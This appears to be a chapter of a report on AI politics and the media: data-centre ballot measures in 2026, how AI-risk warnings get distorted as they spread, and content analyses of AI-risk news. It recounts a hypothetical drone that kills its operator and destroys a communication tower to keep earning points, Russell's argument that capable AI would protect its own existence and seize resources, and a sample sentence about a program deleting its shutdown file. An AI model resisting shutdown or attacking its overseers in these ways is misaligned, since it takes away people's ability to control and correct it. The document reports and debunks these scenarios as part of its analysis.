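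Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the industry group Chamber of Progress, takes the opposing view. According to The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), he observed that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data-centre bans did better than those who did. This comparison could also mislead, because some of the bans' supporters were running in states that are hard for Democrats to win. Gina Hinojosa, for example, promised a moratorium and won in Texas, where Democrats hadn't held the governorship for decades.

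The threat of losing an election may have affected decisions before anybody voted. Texas governor Greg Abbott had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott never said he did this to win votes, but the timing fits, and he faced a serious opponent, Hinojosa, who kept attacking him on the subject and went on to beat him.

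An election can also change AI policy by putting someone with an interest in it into office, even if AI had nothing to do with their victory. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, will now be in Congress, though most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Donors can't count on the candidates they help to support their positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

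### Why towns can stop data centres

Local campaigns had much clearer results. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose tighter rules in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals, but all show an overwhelming defeat for the industry. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, so the results aren't nationally representative. However, 76 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, which suggests that other places would vote the same way.

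Local campaigns against data centres start from problems that people can see. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter who knocked on doors in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Residents who fear higher bills, noise or a water shortage know what they would gain by stopping a data centre. The benefit of testing AI systems is much harder to picture, because if the tests work, the harm they are meant to prevent never occurs.

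Residents also know whom to blame for a local decision, whereas responsibility for a stalled federal AI bill is spread across committees, party leaders, hundreds of legislators and the president. In Piqua, Ohio, city commissioners approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that a year later, voters banned data centres from the city by two to one and removed three commissioners from office, including the mayor.

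Voters can also make the decision themselves. According to Mother Jones, more than half of the November measures began with citizens rather than officials. Campaigners didn't need to persuade a legislator to introduce a bill, and they knew the date of the vote. Americans can't vote directly on a federal law. They can vote for a member of Congress who supports one, but that member also has positions on the economy, immigration and the war.

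Local campaigners also benefit from having a simple demand. Residents can understand a ban, or a cap on a data centre's power use, without technical training, so companies have less of the advantage they enjoy in what Culpepper calls quiet politics. One campaign group, Data Center Resistance, estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if that figure is exaggerated, the spending did not achieve its aim.

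Opposition also crosses party lines when people are asked about their own neighbourhoods, and Republicans who want more AI data centres in the country can still vote against a local one. In the Times poll, 47 percent of Republicans opposed building AI data centres in the United States. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55 percent opposed building one in their own community.

The most widely repeated estimates of how much construction this opposition has stopped are in dollars, such as the claim that it stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. These estimates appear to come from Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI security company 10a Labs. They count delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so they exaggerate how much construction has been lost for good. A developer who gives up on one town may also build in another.

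A figure in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* suggests a much smaller effect. The article reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Both figures could be right, because towns can ban data centres before anybody proposes one, and developers can withdraw from a hostile town that has no ban. State law also often protects approved projects, so bans seldom affect them.

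Many of the November measures were also milder than the headlines suggested. Several apply only to data centres that would use more than a certain amount of power, often 25 megawatts, and a moratorium in Maine lasts just 180 days. This is roughly what opponents say they want, since 56 percent of the people who opposed data centres in the Times poll preferred limits on construction to a complete ban, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Other measures were stricter, such as a local government's ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, reported in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

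### Does stopping a data centre make AI safer?

People who worry about advanced AI have good reason to doubt that these victories help them. The measures cover power, land, public consultation and timing, so a company can obey all of them and still release a dangerous system without testing it.

Most protesters aren't asking for AI safety. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Companies could meet most of these objections by paying for their own power, using less water and building farther from houses. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, responded to the Ohio results with a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and the strain on local power and water. If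 such promises satisfy the protesters, the pressure will disappear without changing how companies develop AI.

Companies can also build elsewhere. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, cites Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, though it doesn't show that American protests caused it. Local limits may even help companies that are already ahead. The National Law Review article says scarcity makes existing data centres more valuable, and a large AI company that already has plenty of computing power would suffer less than a newcomer.

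Wider restrictions could slow AI development, because companies need enormous computing power to train advanced systems. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to research cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. If Hinojosa keeps her promise of a moratorium, it could slow development more than any safety law has. Campaigners who want more time for safety research would welcome the delay. But a shortage of computing power would slow careful companies as well as careless ones, and a company in a hurry might cut back on testing to save it.

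The protests could also help indirectly by showing politicians that voters will punish them for siding with AI companies. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and used to manage Republican campaigns, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent a wider fear of losing jobs to AI. If he's right, a legislator who took up the issue because of power bills might later support audits or incident reports.

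So far, the movements against AI extinction risk and against data centres have little to do with each other. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a left-wing critic's book event why the two groups seem so disconnected, which made the audience laugh. That's one blogger's anecdote, but it fits the reasons that protesters give in surveys. The new Congress will provide better evidence, because Will Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres, will have to decide whether to support AI safety legislation such as the FRONTIER Act, which wouldn't lower electricity bills.

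## How do safety messages get distorted on their way to a mass audience?

A warning about AI usually passes through several people before it reaches the public. A researcher writes a paper, a press officer summarises it, a reporter works from the summary, an editor adds a headline, and readers repeat the headline to their friends. Each of them has to leave something out, but they distort the message only if what they drop or add would change how a sensible reader judges it.

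### What people keep when they pass on a risk

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments on retelling in 1932. *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* describes his method, in which one person reads a text and later recalls it from memory, a second person reads that recollection instead of the original and recalls it in turn, and so on down a chain. Bartlett's British participants gradually changed a Native American story until it fitted their own culture.

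Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, adapted the method to discussions of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, which the researchers had taken from the first page of Google results, and then discussed it with a second participant for as long as they liked. The first person then left, the second talked to a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains, analysed up to ten people in each, and used transcripts to track 61 separate pieces of information.

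Most of the information disappeared as it was passed along. In one typical chain, the first participant mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen survived into the second conversation and three into the last, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains moved to different topics too. One ended up on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. At the start, an average of 53 percent of the information discussed in one chain was absent from any other given chain, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 percent.

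The tone of the message was preserved better than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues had coders mark each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Both positive and negative sentences became rarer, but the positive ones disappeared faster. On their fitted curves, about 24 percent of the negative sentences and 11 percent of the positive ones remained by the tenth position. A discussion that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end with about two negative sentences for every positive one.

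The chance that a piece of information would be lost or changed hardly differed between categories such as side effects and personal anecdotes, which suggests that frightening facts weren't simply more memorable. The speakers' own opinions seem to have mattered more. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to keep the negative statements and drop the positive ones, and people who were less worried tended to do the opposite, though the correlation was weak.

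Listeners then moved part of the way towards the tone they had heard. The researchers describe this with a simple equation:

new judgement = old judgement + s × (tone of message − old judgement)

Judgements of danger run from 0, for not dangerous at all, to 1, for extremely dangerous. In the experiment, a message moved a listener's judgement about 45 percent of the way towards its tone, which is the share of negative sentences among those that took a side. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a conversation that is 80 percent negative would move to 0.58. She then passes on a message that leans slightly towards her new view, so small biases can grow from one person to the next. In computer simulations of like-minded groups, even a balanced message came to match what the group already believed, and after that it no longer changed anyone's mind.

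The participants' average initial judgement of chemicals in food and cosmetics was about 0.65, so they were already somewhat wary. The researchers had asked about these chemicals because nobody knew enough about triclosan to have a view. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a wary public talks about a risk, and the simulations suggest that a relaxed public would play the same risk down. Most American voters expect AI to do more harm than good, so they would probably pass on their unease more reliably than any particular reason for it. Someone who hears a warning about losing control of AI may repeat it as a warning about AI in general, and the next person may add details about job losses or power bills.

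These participants had only their memories, whereas a reporter can copy a sentence exactly, so the chains are a better model of conversation among readers than of journalism. We also shouldn't assume that frightened people exaggerate more. A later experiment gave participants the same six articles, asked them to write a message to somebody else, and found that acute stress reduced the social amplification of risk perception (*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*).

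Moussaïd and colleagues tested part of the social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. According to the summary in *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19*, people and organisations act as "amplification stations". Each picks out certain features of an event or a research result, interprets them, and passes the interpretation on. The public's reaction can then cause harm far beyond the original event, such as higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions.

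A station can also make a risk seem smaller. Rishi Sunak both raised and played down the risk in his speech before the Bletchley summit, when he quoted the extinction statement and then told voters not to lose sleep over it. The framework is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a source of predictions, because almost any public reaction would fit it. Moussaïd and colleagues noted that researchers had widely accepted it but seldom tested it.

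### How a survey became "half of AI researchers"

During 2023, people who wrote and spoke about AI often repeated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), in which AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers about catastrophe in three ways. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

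| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction", assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 10% |

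Each respondent saw only a random selection of the survey's questions, and roughly 150 people answered each of the last two. The popular claim could have come from either of two results. On the "extremely bad" question, 48 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. On the question about control, the median was 10 percent, so at least half gave 10 percent or more.

Anyone who used the control question chose the most dramatic of the three medians and the hardest to explain. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, because the second includes the first. AI Impacts suggests that the higher figure may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or may reflect people's tendency to find more specific stories more believable. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that the median was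 close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so a small difference between the groups could have moved it from one to the other.

Journalists have an incentive to select alarming messages. Freethink quotes a deleted tweet in which Steve Rose of the Guardian said his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI attracted five times as many readers as his piece on best-case scenarios. That compares only two articles by one writer, but a Financial Times essay about the dangers of "God-like AI" was also the site's most-read story on the day it appeared.

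The retold claim also lost most of its qualifications. The 48 percent was a share of respondents, and five out of six researchers whom AI Impacts contacted hadn't responded. Respondents estimated the chance of any "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction given as an example. A quarter of them put that chance at zero. The average estimate was 14 percent, compared with 24 percent for an extremely good outcome.

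Respondents to the "extremely bad" question also had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, with no date specified. If a report leaves out that assumption, a 10 percent chance of extinction sounds like a forecast about the systems companies sell now. Some coverage went much further and presented a possibility as a prediction. TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023, and Freethink sums up the message of that period's coverage as "AI will kill us all", which few of the researchers in the survey believed.

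Still, the claim about half of AI researchers wasn't far wrong. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and got 2,778 responses. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, adds that the median was 5 percent even among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, so safety campaigners can't have produced that result by answering in large numbers. An accurate version of the claim, only a few words longer, would be that about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of something as bad as extinction.

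Sceptics have also simplified the survey in misleading ways. AI Impacts assigned the extinction questions at random, so not every respondent saw them, but some sceptics took the small number of answers as a sign that most respondents had skipped them. In the 2023 survey, 96 percent of the people who saw a typical question answered it.

The 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, including Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* (2024). Five percent was the middle answer in a wide spread of guesses, but the headline presents it as a shared belief. Gizmodo did better further down its article, where it described the researchers' overwhelming feeling as uncertainty and reported that about 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The headline of a critical essay in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic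 Risks*, also dropped a qualification, since the line underneath said only that the survey "may have been biased".

### The drone that never attacked anyone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone whose task was to destroy enemy missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed. In his account, when the operator began refusing permission, the drone killed him. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

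No such test had taken place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* includes both the original account and Hamilton's correction, in which he told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

The most serious error came from Hamilton himself, who told the audience "we were training it in simulation", according to the society's summary of his talk. Reporters who repeated this quoted a senior officer accurately. The society added some drama by heading the passage "Is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer system in the Terminator films, as Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023) points out. Vice (2023) then reported that an AI drone had gone rogue and killed its operator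 in a simulated Air Force test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* found that people shared the account widely on social media before the society published its correction on 2 June.

An imagined scenario had become an experimental result, which is much stronger evidence. A thought experiment can show that a badly designed scoring system might reward killing the operator, but only a test can show that real software finds that strategy. A test also has details that a reporter can check. The War Zone asked sensible questions about those details, such as why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. It had asked the Air Force for more information but published before it got an answer.

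Vice updated its text and headline twice on 2 June, about six and a half hours apart. But an online correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the first version, and The War Zone's page address still contains the words "went full terminator in air force test".

The correction led to another distortion. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists critics' complaints about researchers who work on existential risk, including that they fabricated a story about an AI that tries to eliminate its operator. If this refers to Hamilton's drone, as it seems to, the critics are blaming safety researchers for an Air Force officer's mistake.

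### Evil robots

People often describe software as if it had human thoughts and motives. Hamilton, for example, said his imaginary drone "started realizing" that the operator was keeping it from earning points. Headlines can make this much worse. Freethink quotes one from 2023 that read "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!"

In computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the technical argument for worrying about advanced AI, the concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of its objective. If that objective differs slightly from what people want, a very capable system may pursue it in ways that are disastrous for them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The system will also tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. The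 argument doesn't require the machine to be evil or even conscious. AI Impacts' 2022 survey quoted Russell's version, and 58 percent of respondents said it points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

People who think the danger comes from malice can dismiss it once they notice that chatbots have no feelings. They may also look for the wrong warning signs, since a system pursuing a badly chosen goal could be polite.

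Freethink advises journalists not to write that an AI "wants" or even "behaves". This goes too far, because people have long talked about how engines and markets behave, and it is hard to describe an AI agent without saying what it is trying to do. A reporter can avoid most of the confusion by stating the system's instructions and what it then did. For example, "The program deleted the file that would have shut it down" is already alarming, so the reporter doesn't need to add that the program was afraid.

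### Two camps

Journalists like to present disagreements as having two sides. The 2023 pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but some researchers who study present harms criticized it as a distraction. Bristow and colleagues describe how press coverage, open letters and social media posts helped turn this disagreement into a contest between "AI ethics", which supposedly cares only about present harms such as bias, and "AI safety", which supposedly cares only about extinction.

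They accept that the two groups disagree, above all about how likely AI is to escape human control. But both groups want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough. People within each group also disagree with one another, for instance about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use. The usual labels are misleading too, because the "near-term" problem of bias will be around for the foreseeable future, and the "long-term" problem of losing control of AI could do serious harm within a decade.

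A news article that accurately quotes one person from each camp can still mislead readers into thinking they must choose between protecting people from biased software and preventing a catastrophe, when a single law on testing could address both. Researchers also contributed to this problem by attacking each other online and in open letters.

### How much can a large audience take in?

Two essays from communities that worry about AI risk argue that some of a message is inevitably lost as it spreads. Vaughan (2017) wrote one of them, *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. The essay compares ways of spreading an idea by how many points they can cover, how deeply they can cover them, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and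 whether the speaker gets feedback and can adjust. A long private conversation does well on all four measures, while an argument about politics on Twitter does badly.

Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. The philosophical argument covers questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job and which careers suit which people. Press coverage reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan worries that such coverage makes more people aware of an idea without making them like it, and so puts off some who would have agreed with the full version. Partly for this reason, the Centre for Effective Altruism moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts and conferences.

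Vaughan's argument is plausible, and he accepts that a larger audience is sometimes worth the simplification. But he doesn't count how many people the headlines put off or attracted. He also assumes that people would generally agree if they understood, which advocates of almost any cause believe about their own ideas.

The other essay, Raemon's *You Get About Five Words*, published on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, argues that the more people you need to coordinate, the less you can communicate to them. Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every working day can communicate millions of words in a year and clear up each confusion as it arises. Ten people might read a couple of books, a hundred might share an understanding of several blog posts, and a thousand might share an understanding of one post. With many thousands, "you have about five words."

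Raemon warned at the top of the essay that all the numbers were made up. The title includes the number without the warning, so it illustrates the essay's own argument. Some qualifications are short enough to survive, such as the word "about". In the comments, Raemon regretted an earlier title, "you have four words", because it "degrades less gracefully" than one with "about" in it.

Writers should choose the five words themselves, because otherwise the person who writes the headline will choose them. One reader who replied to *You Get About Five Words* routinely chooses a short version and gave examples such as "Outside, social distance, wear mask" for advice on Covid-19.

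### When the short version is accurate, and when the sender exaggerates

Some messages lose very little when people shorten them. "Test AI systems before release" states the demand accurately in five words, although a law would also have to define the systems and the tests. The 2023 extinction statement was short enough for newspapers to print in full, and it gave no probability or date for anyone to exaggerate. It also didn't explain how extinction might happen, which left headline writers free to suggest that robots would cause it.

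Whether a simplification does harm depends on what the audience will do with it. A voter who thinks half of all AI researchers fear extinction, when the figure covers only those who answered a survey, would probably vote the same way if she knew the difference. But a voter who believes an Air Force drone attacked its operator in a test is wrong about what the software has done, and may trust the next warning less when she learns it didn't happen. The details matter more for legislators, but they tend to get them from specialists, as earlier sections showed.

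Campaigners make some of the changes to their message themselves, on purpose. Freethink claims that as the public mood became more optimistic, campaigners stopped talking about "human extinction" and began to talk about national security. Freethink's article is openly hostile to them, but the Future of Life Institute's advertisements about human friends and teachers also left out extinction. AI companies may also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Bristow and colleagues list the commercial value of the existential risk narrative among the things that complicate a simple picture of two camps.

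That suspicion shaped the reaction to a post by Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, in September 2026. After a researcher resigned from the company with a warning about extinction, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people treated the post as a communications gaffe or as "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The stark wording was Hubinger's own rather than a journalist's, but the discussion still moved from whether he was right to why he had said it.

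The marketing theory is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, in which Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Companies don't usually want investors to hear that. Axios also pointed out that prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton had given similar estimates for years. So Hubinger doesn't seem to have exaggerated his own view, though his number is a personal judgement.

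The same outlet published an explainer for newcomers that day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Its full headline added "if the worst fears come true", and the article said there is no scientific way to determine the odds. A mass-market article can evidently keep a condition in its headline and admit uncertainty in a single sentence.

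## How does coverage of AI risk differ between outlets, countries and kinds of media?

Content analyses, which count what thousands of articles contain, show that extinction was a small part of AI news from 2022 to 2024, although some people complain that reporters are obsessed with it. Others complain that reporters repeat whatever AI companies announce, and the analyses support this for the years before ChatGPT. These counts are a better test of both complaints than individual headlines, because newspapers have published so many articles about AI that either group can easily find headlines that fit.

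### Coverage before ChatGPT

Most early studies found that coverage was friendly to AI companies. In the 2018 British study described earlier, for example, industry news prompted nearly 60 percent of AI articles. Nielsen describes similar research from Canada, where the press treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. He also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and reported that most researchers found "largely positive evaluations" and a focus on economics.

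Many people who work in AI remember the coverage differently. Nielsen says computer scientists often complain to him in private about relentlessly negative stories and "killer robots". Such stories did exist, but engineers may remember them better than reports of product launches. The mix of coverage also seems to have changed when ChatGPT arrived. Early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promises that it would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

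### How much of the news is about extinction?

The broadest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT" or "facial recognition". They kept the articles they could download from national outlets with a rating for political leaning, which left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

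GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did most of the reading. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each harm in a sentence, and sorted the summaries into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles, or 38 percent of the sample. The table gives each category's share of those 16,312 articles, and one article can count in several categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles that mention a harm |
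|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as mental health and over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as hate speech and sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of the whole sample. The percentage of AI news is probably a little higher, because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system" and would have caught some articles that had little to do with AI.

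Allaham and colleagues measured GPT-4o's errors by comparing its choices with 1,060 summaries that two of them had sorted by hand. The model found 95 percent of the summaries they considered existential, but they had put a quarter of those it labelled existential in other categories. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true existential share would be closer to 6 percent, though this correction is rough because the test included only 38 existential summaries. GPT-4o recognised only about five of the 97 summaries that the researchers said described no harm, so the results probably overstate how much of the news was about risk.

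The table also leaves out six categories that GPT-4o couldn't identify reliably. One of them, failures and misuse of AI systems, was the third most common in the sample sorted by hand. Existential risk came eighth out of twelve in that sample.

In the paper's appendix, the instructions to GPT-4o define existential threats as unequal access to AI. This looks like a copying mistake, since the definition nearly matches the one for ethical risks. GPT-4o still found almost all the summaries about existential threats, so it either received the right definition or relied on the category's name.

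None of these problems could raise 7 percent to a majority, so the claim that extinction dominated AI news is wrong for the period overall. It may still be right for particular weeks, because the figures are averages over 34 months, and the extinction statement and TIME's "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover appeared close together in late spring 2023. A single magazine cover can also attract more attention than hundreds of short articles about privacy.

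Some critics claim instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that stories about catastrophe obscure conflicts over energy, water, labour and the use of people's data. Almost four times as many articles mentioned existential risks as environmental ones, which partly supports this claim. But among articles that mentioned a harm, 25.3 percent mentioned economic risks, 13.6 percent privacy and 13.0 percent discrimination, all well above the share that mentioned extinction. The small number of environmental stories also doesn't prove that stories about extinction displaced them, since reporters may have had less to write about before data centres became a campaign issue.

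The complaint that reporters are too easy on AI companies is harder to judge for coverage after 2022. GPT-4o found no mention of harm in 62 percent of the articles, which is consistent with the complaint. But an article about a new chip or a school's chatbot can be fair without mentioning a harm, and Allaham and colleagues didn't record who supplied each story. Repeating the 2018 British study, which counted sources and company announcements, would be a better test.

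### Left and right in American news

In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent) and environmental risk less often (0.7 percent compared with 2.4 percent). Outlets at both ends of the political spectrum mentioned most kinds of risk more often than centrist outlets did.

The same researchers looked more closely at American politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which covers the same months in six countries. They used seven risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o sorted harms into these broader categories more accurately, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.60 in the larger study, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

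The American part of the sample contains 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The researchers took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site. The table shows how often the outlets furthest to the left and right mentioned four of the seven kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
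| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be biased against conservatives because its training data included Wikipedia. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of facial recognition. Right-leaning outlets also warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-leaning ones warned that AI would help far-right conspiracy theorists spread false claims of voter fraud. Readers on both sides could agree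 that AI is biased but want nearly opposite rules.

This study puts extinction in the same category as ordinary weaknesses in chatbots, AI safety and system failures. Within that category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that might wipe out humanity or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on how poorly the systems worked, such as how easily users could break ChatGPT's guardrails. The researchers support this contrast with examples rather than counts, but it fits the gap in coverage of existential risk in their larger study.

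Only 5.8 percent of the American articles, roughly 460, came from right-leaning outlets, so one or two busy websites could account for much of the pattern. The statistical tests also treat each article as independent, although outlets often copy stories from one another.

A close reading of Fox News, the largest conservative outlet, supports the finding about "woke" AI. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, examined how Fox has discussed AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. Fox presented the risk mainly as a Chinese threat to the United States, as ideological overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals must guard against themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism.

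Extinction isn't one of Hansen's three themes, which is consistent with the counts, since even in right-leaning outlets more than 90 percent of the articles about harms didn't mention existential risk. So a conservative audience that has heard a lot about dangerous AI may not have heard safety campaigners' argument. Someone who thinks the danger is China may want American companies to move faster.

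Hansen also argues that this coverage limits which regulations people regard as legitimate. That is plausible, but we would need to study viewers to confirm it. Hansen openly wants a different public conversation, centred on "human flourishing", and a reader more sympathetic to Fox might have described the same material differently.

The American pattern may not hold in other countries, and it may be recent. In the 2018 British study, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A later study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation. American conservatives seem to have taken up the issue of AI bias after chatbots began to answer political questions.

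### Differences between countries

Societal risks came first and legal risks second in all six regions of the 27-country study. Allaham and colleagues suggest that technology companies' influence and shared ideas of what makes a good story may explain the similarity. Another possible explanation is that they searched only English-language news, which in countries such as Japan or Germany is written largely for foreigners. American articles also made up 43 percent of the sample, so the "global" averages are close to the American ones.

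Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of articles about harms in both Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7 percent in North America, and was rarest in Africa. The regional labels can mislead, since more than nine-tenths of the Middle Eastern sample came from Israel and the rest from Turkey. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of right-leaning articles about harms mentioned existential risk and 61.5 percent mentioned societal risks, but there were very few such articles. Both percentages match a sample of 13, in which 3 articles mentioned existential risk and 8 mentioned societal risks.

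The six-country study found larger differences on everyday concerns. South African outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harms in 44.6 percent of their articles about AI's harms, while Israeli outlets did so in 25.1 percent. The share mentioning malicious use ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. Israel and South Africa had the most coverage of discrimination and toxic content, at about a quarter of articles each. The researchers think apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may have made journalists in those countries more alert to these harms, though they didn't test this.

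Nielsen cites earlier research by Weili Wang and colleagues that compared coverage in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022. Debates about AI tended to reflect each country's priorities, hopes and fears. A campaign that works in one country may therefore need different examples in another, even if newspapers in both rank the risks in the same order.

### Newspapers, videos and forums

Many people hear about AI from videos and online forums rather than newspapers. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how five kinds of media covered the use of language models in health. They collected 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024: American news articles, press releases about research, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts. A smaller version of GPT-4o labelled the risks each item mentioned.

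News was the least positive of the five media compared, with a roughly neutral tone on average, while YouTube and TikTok were the most positive. The overall tone became more positive over the two years studied. News articles were also the most likely to place a story in a wider social or political context, doing so 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent on TikTok and 6.2 percent on Reddit.

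The most common warning, that language models could spread false or biased information, appeared in 78.9 percent of news articles, 76.1 percent of YouTube videos and 56.8 percent of press releases. TikTok and Reddit users mentioned risks less often. About 27 percent of the TikTok videos and 31 percent of the Reddit posts discussed language models as therapy, a particularly sensitive use, but only 3.3 percent of the videos and 6.2 percent of the posts mentioned that AI might damage the relationships that good care depends on.

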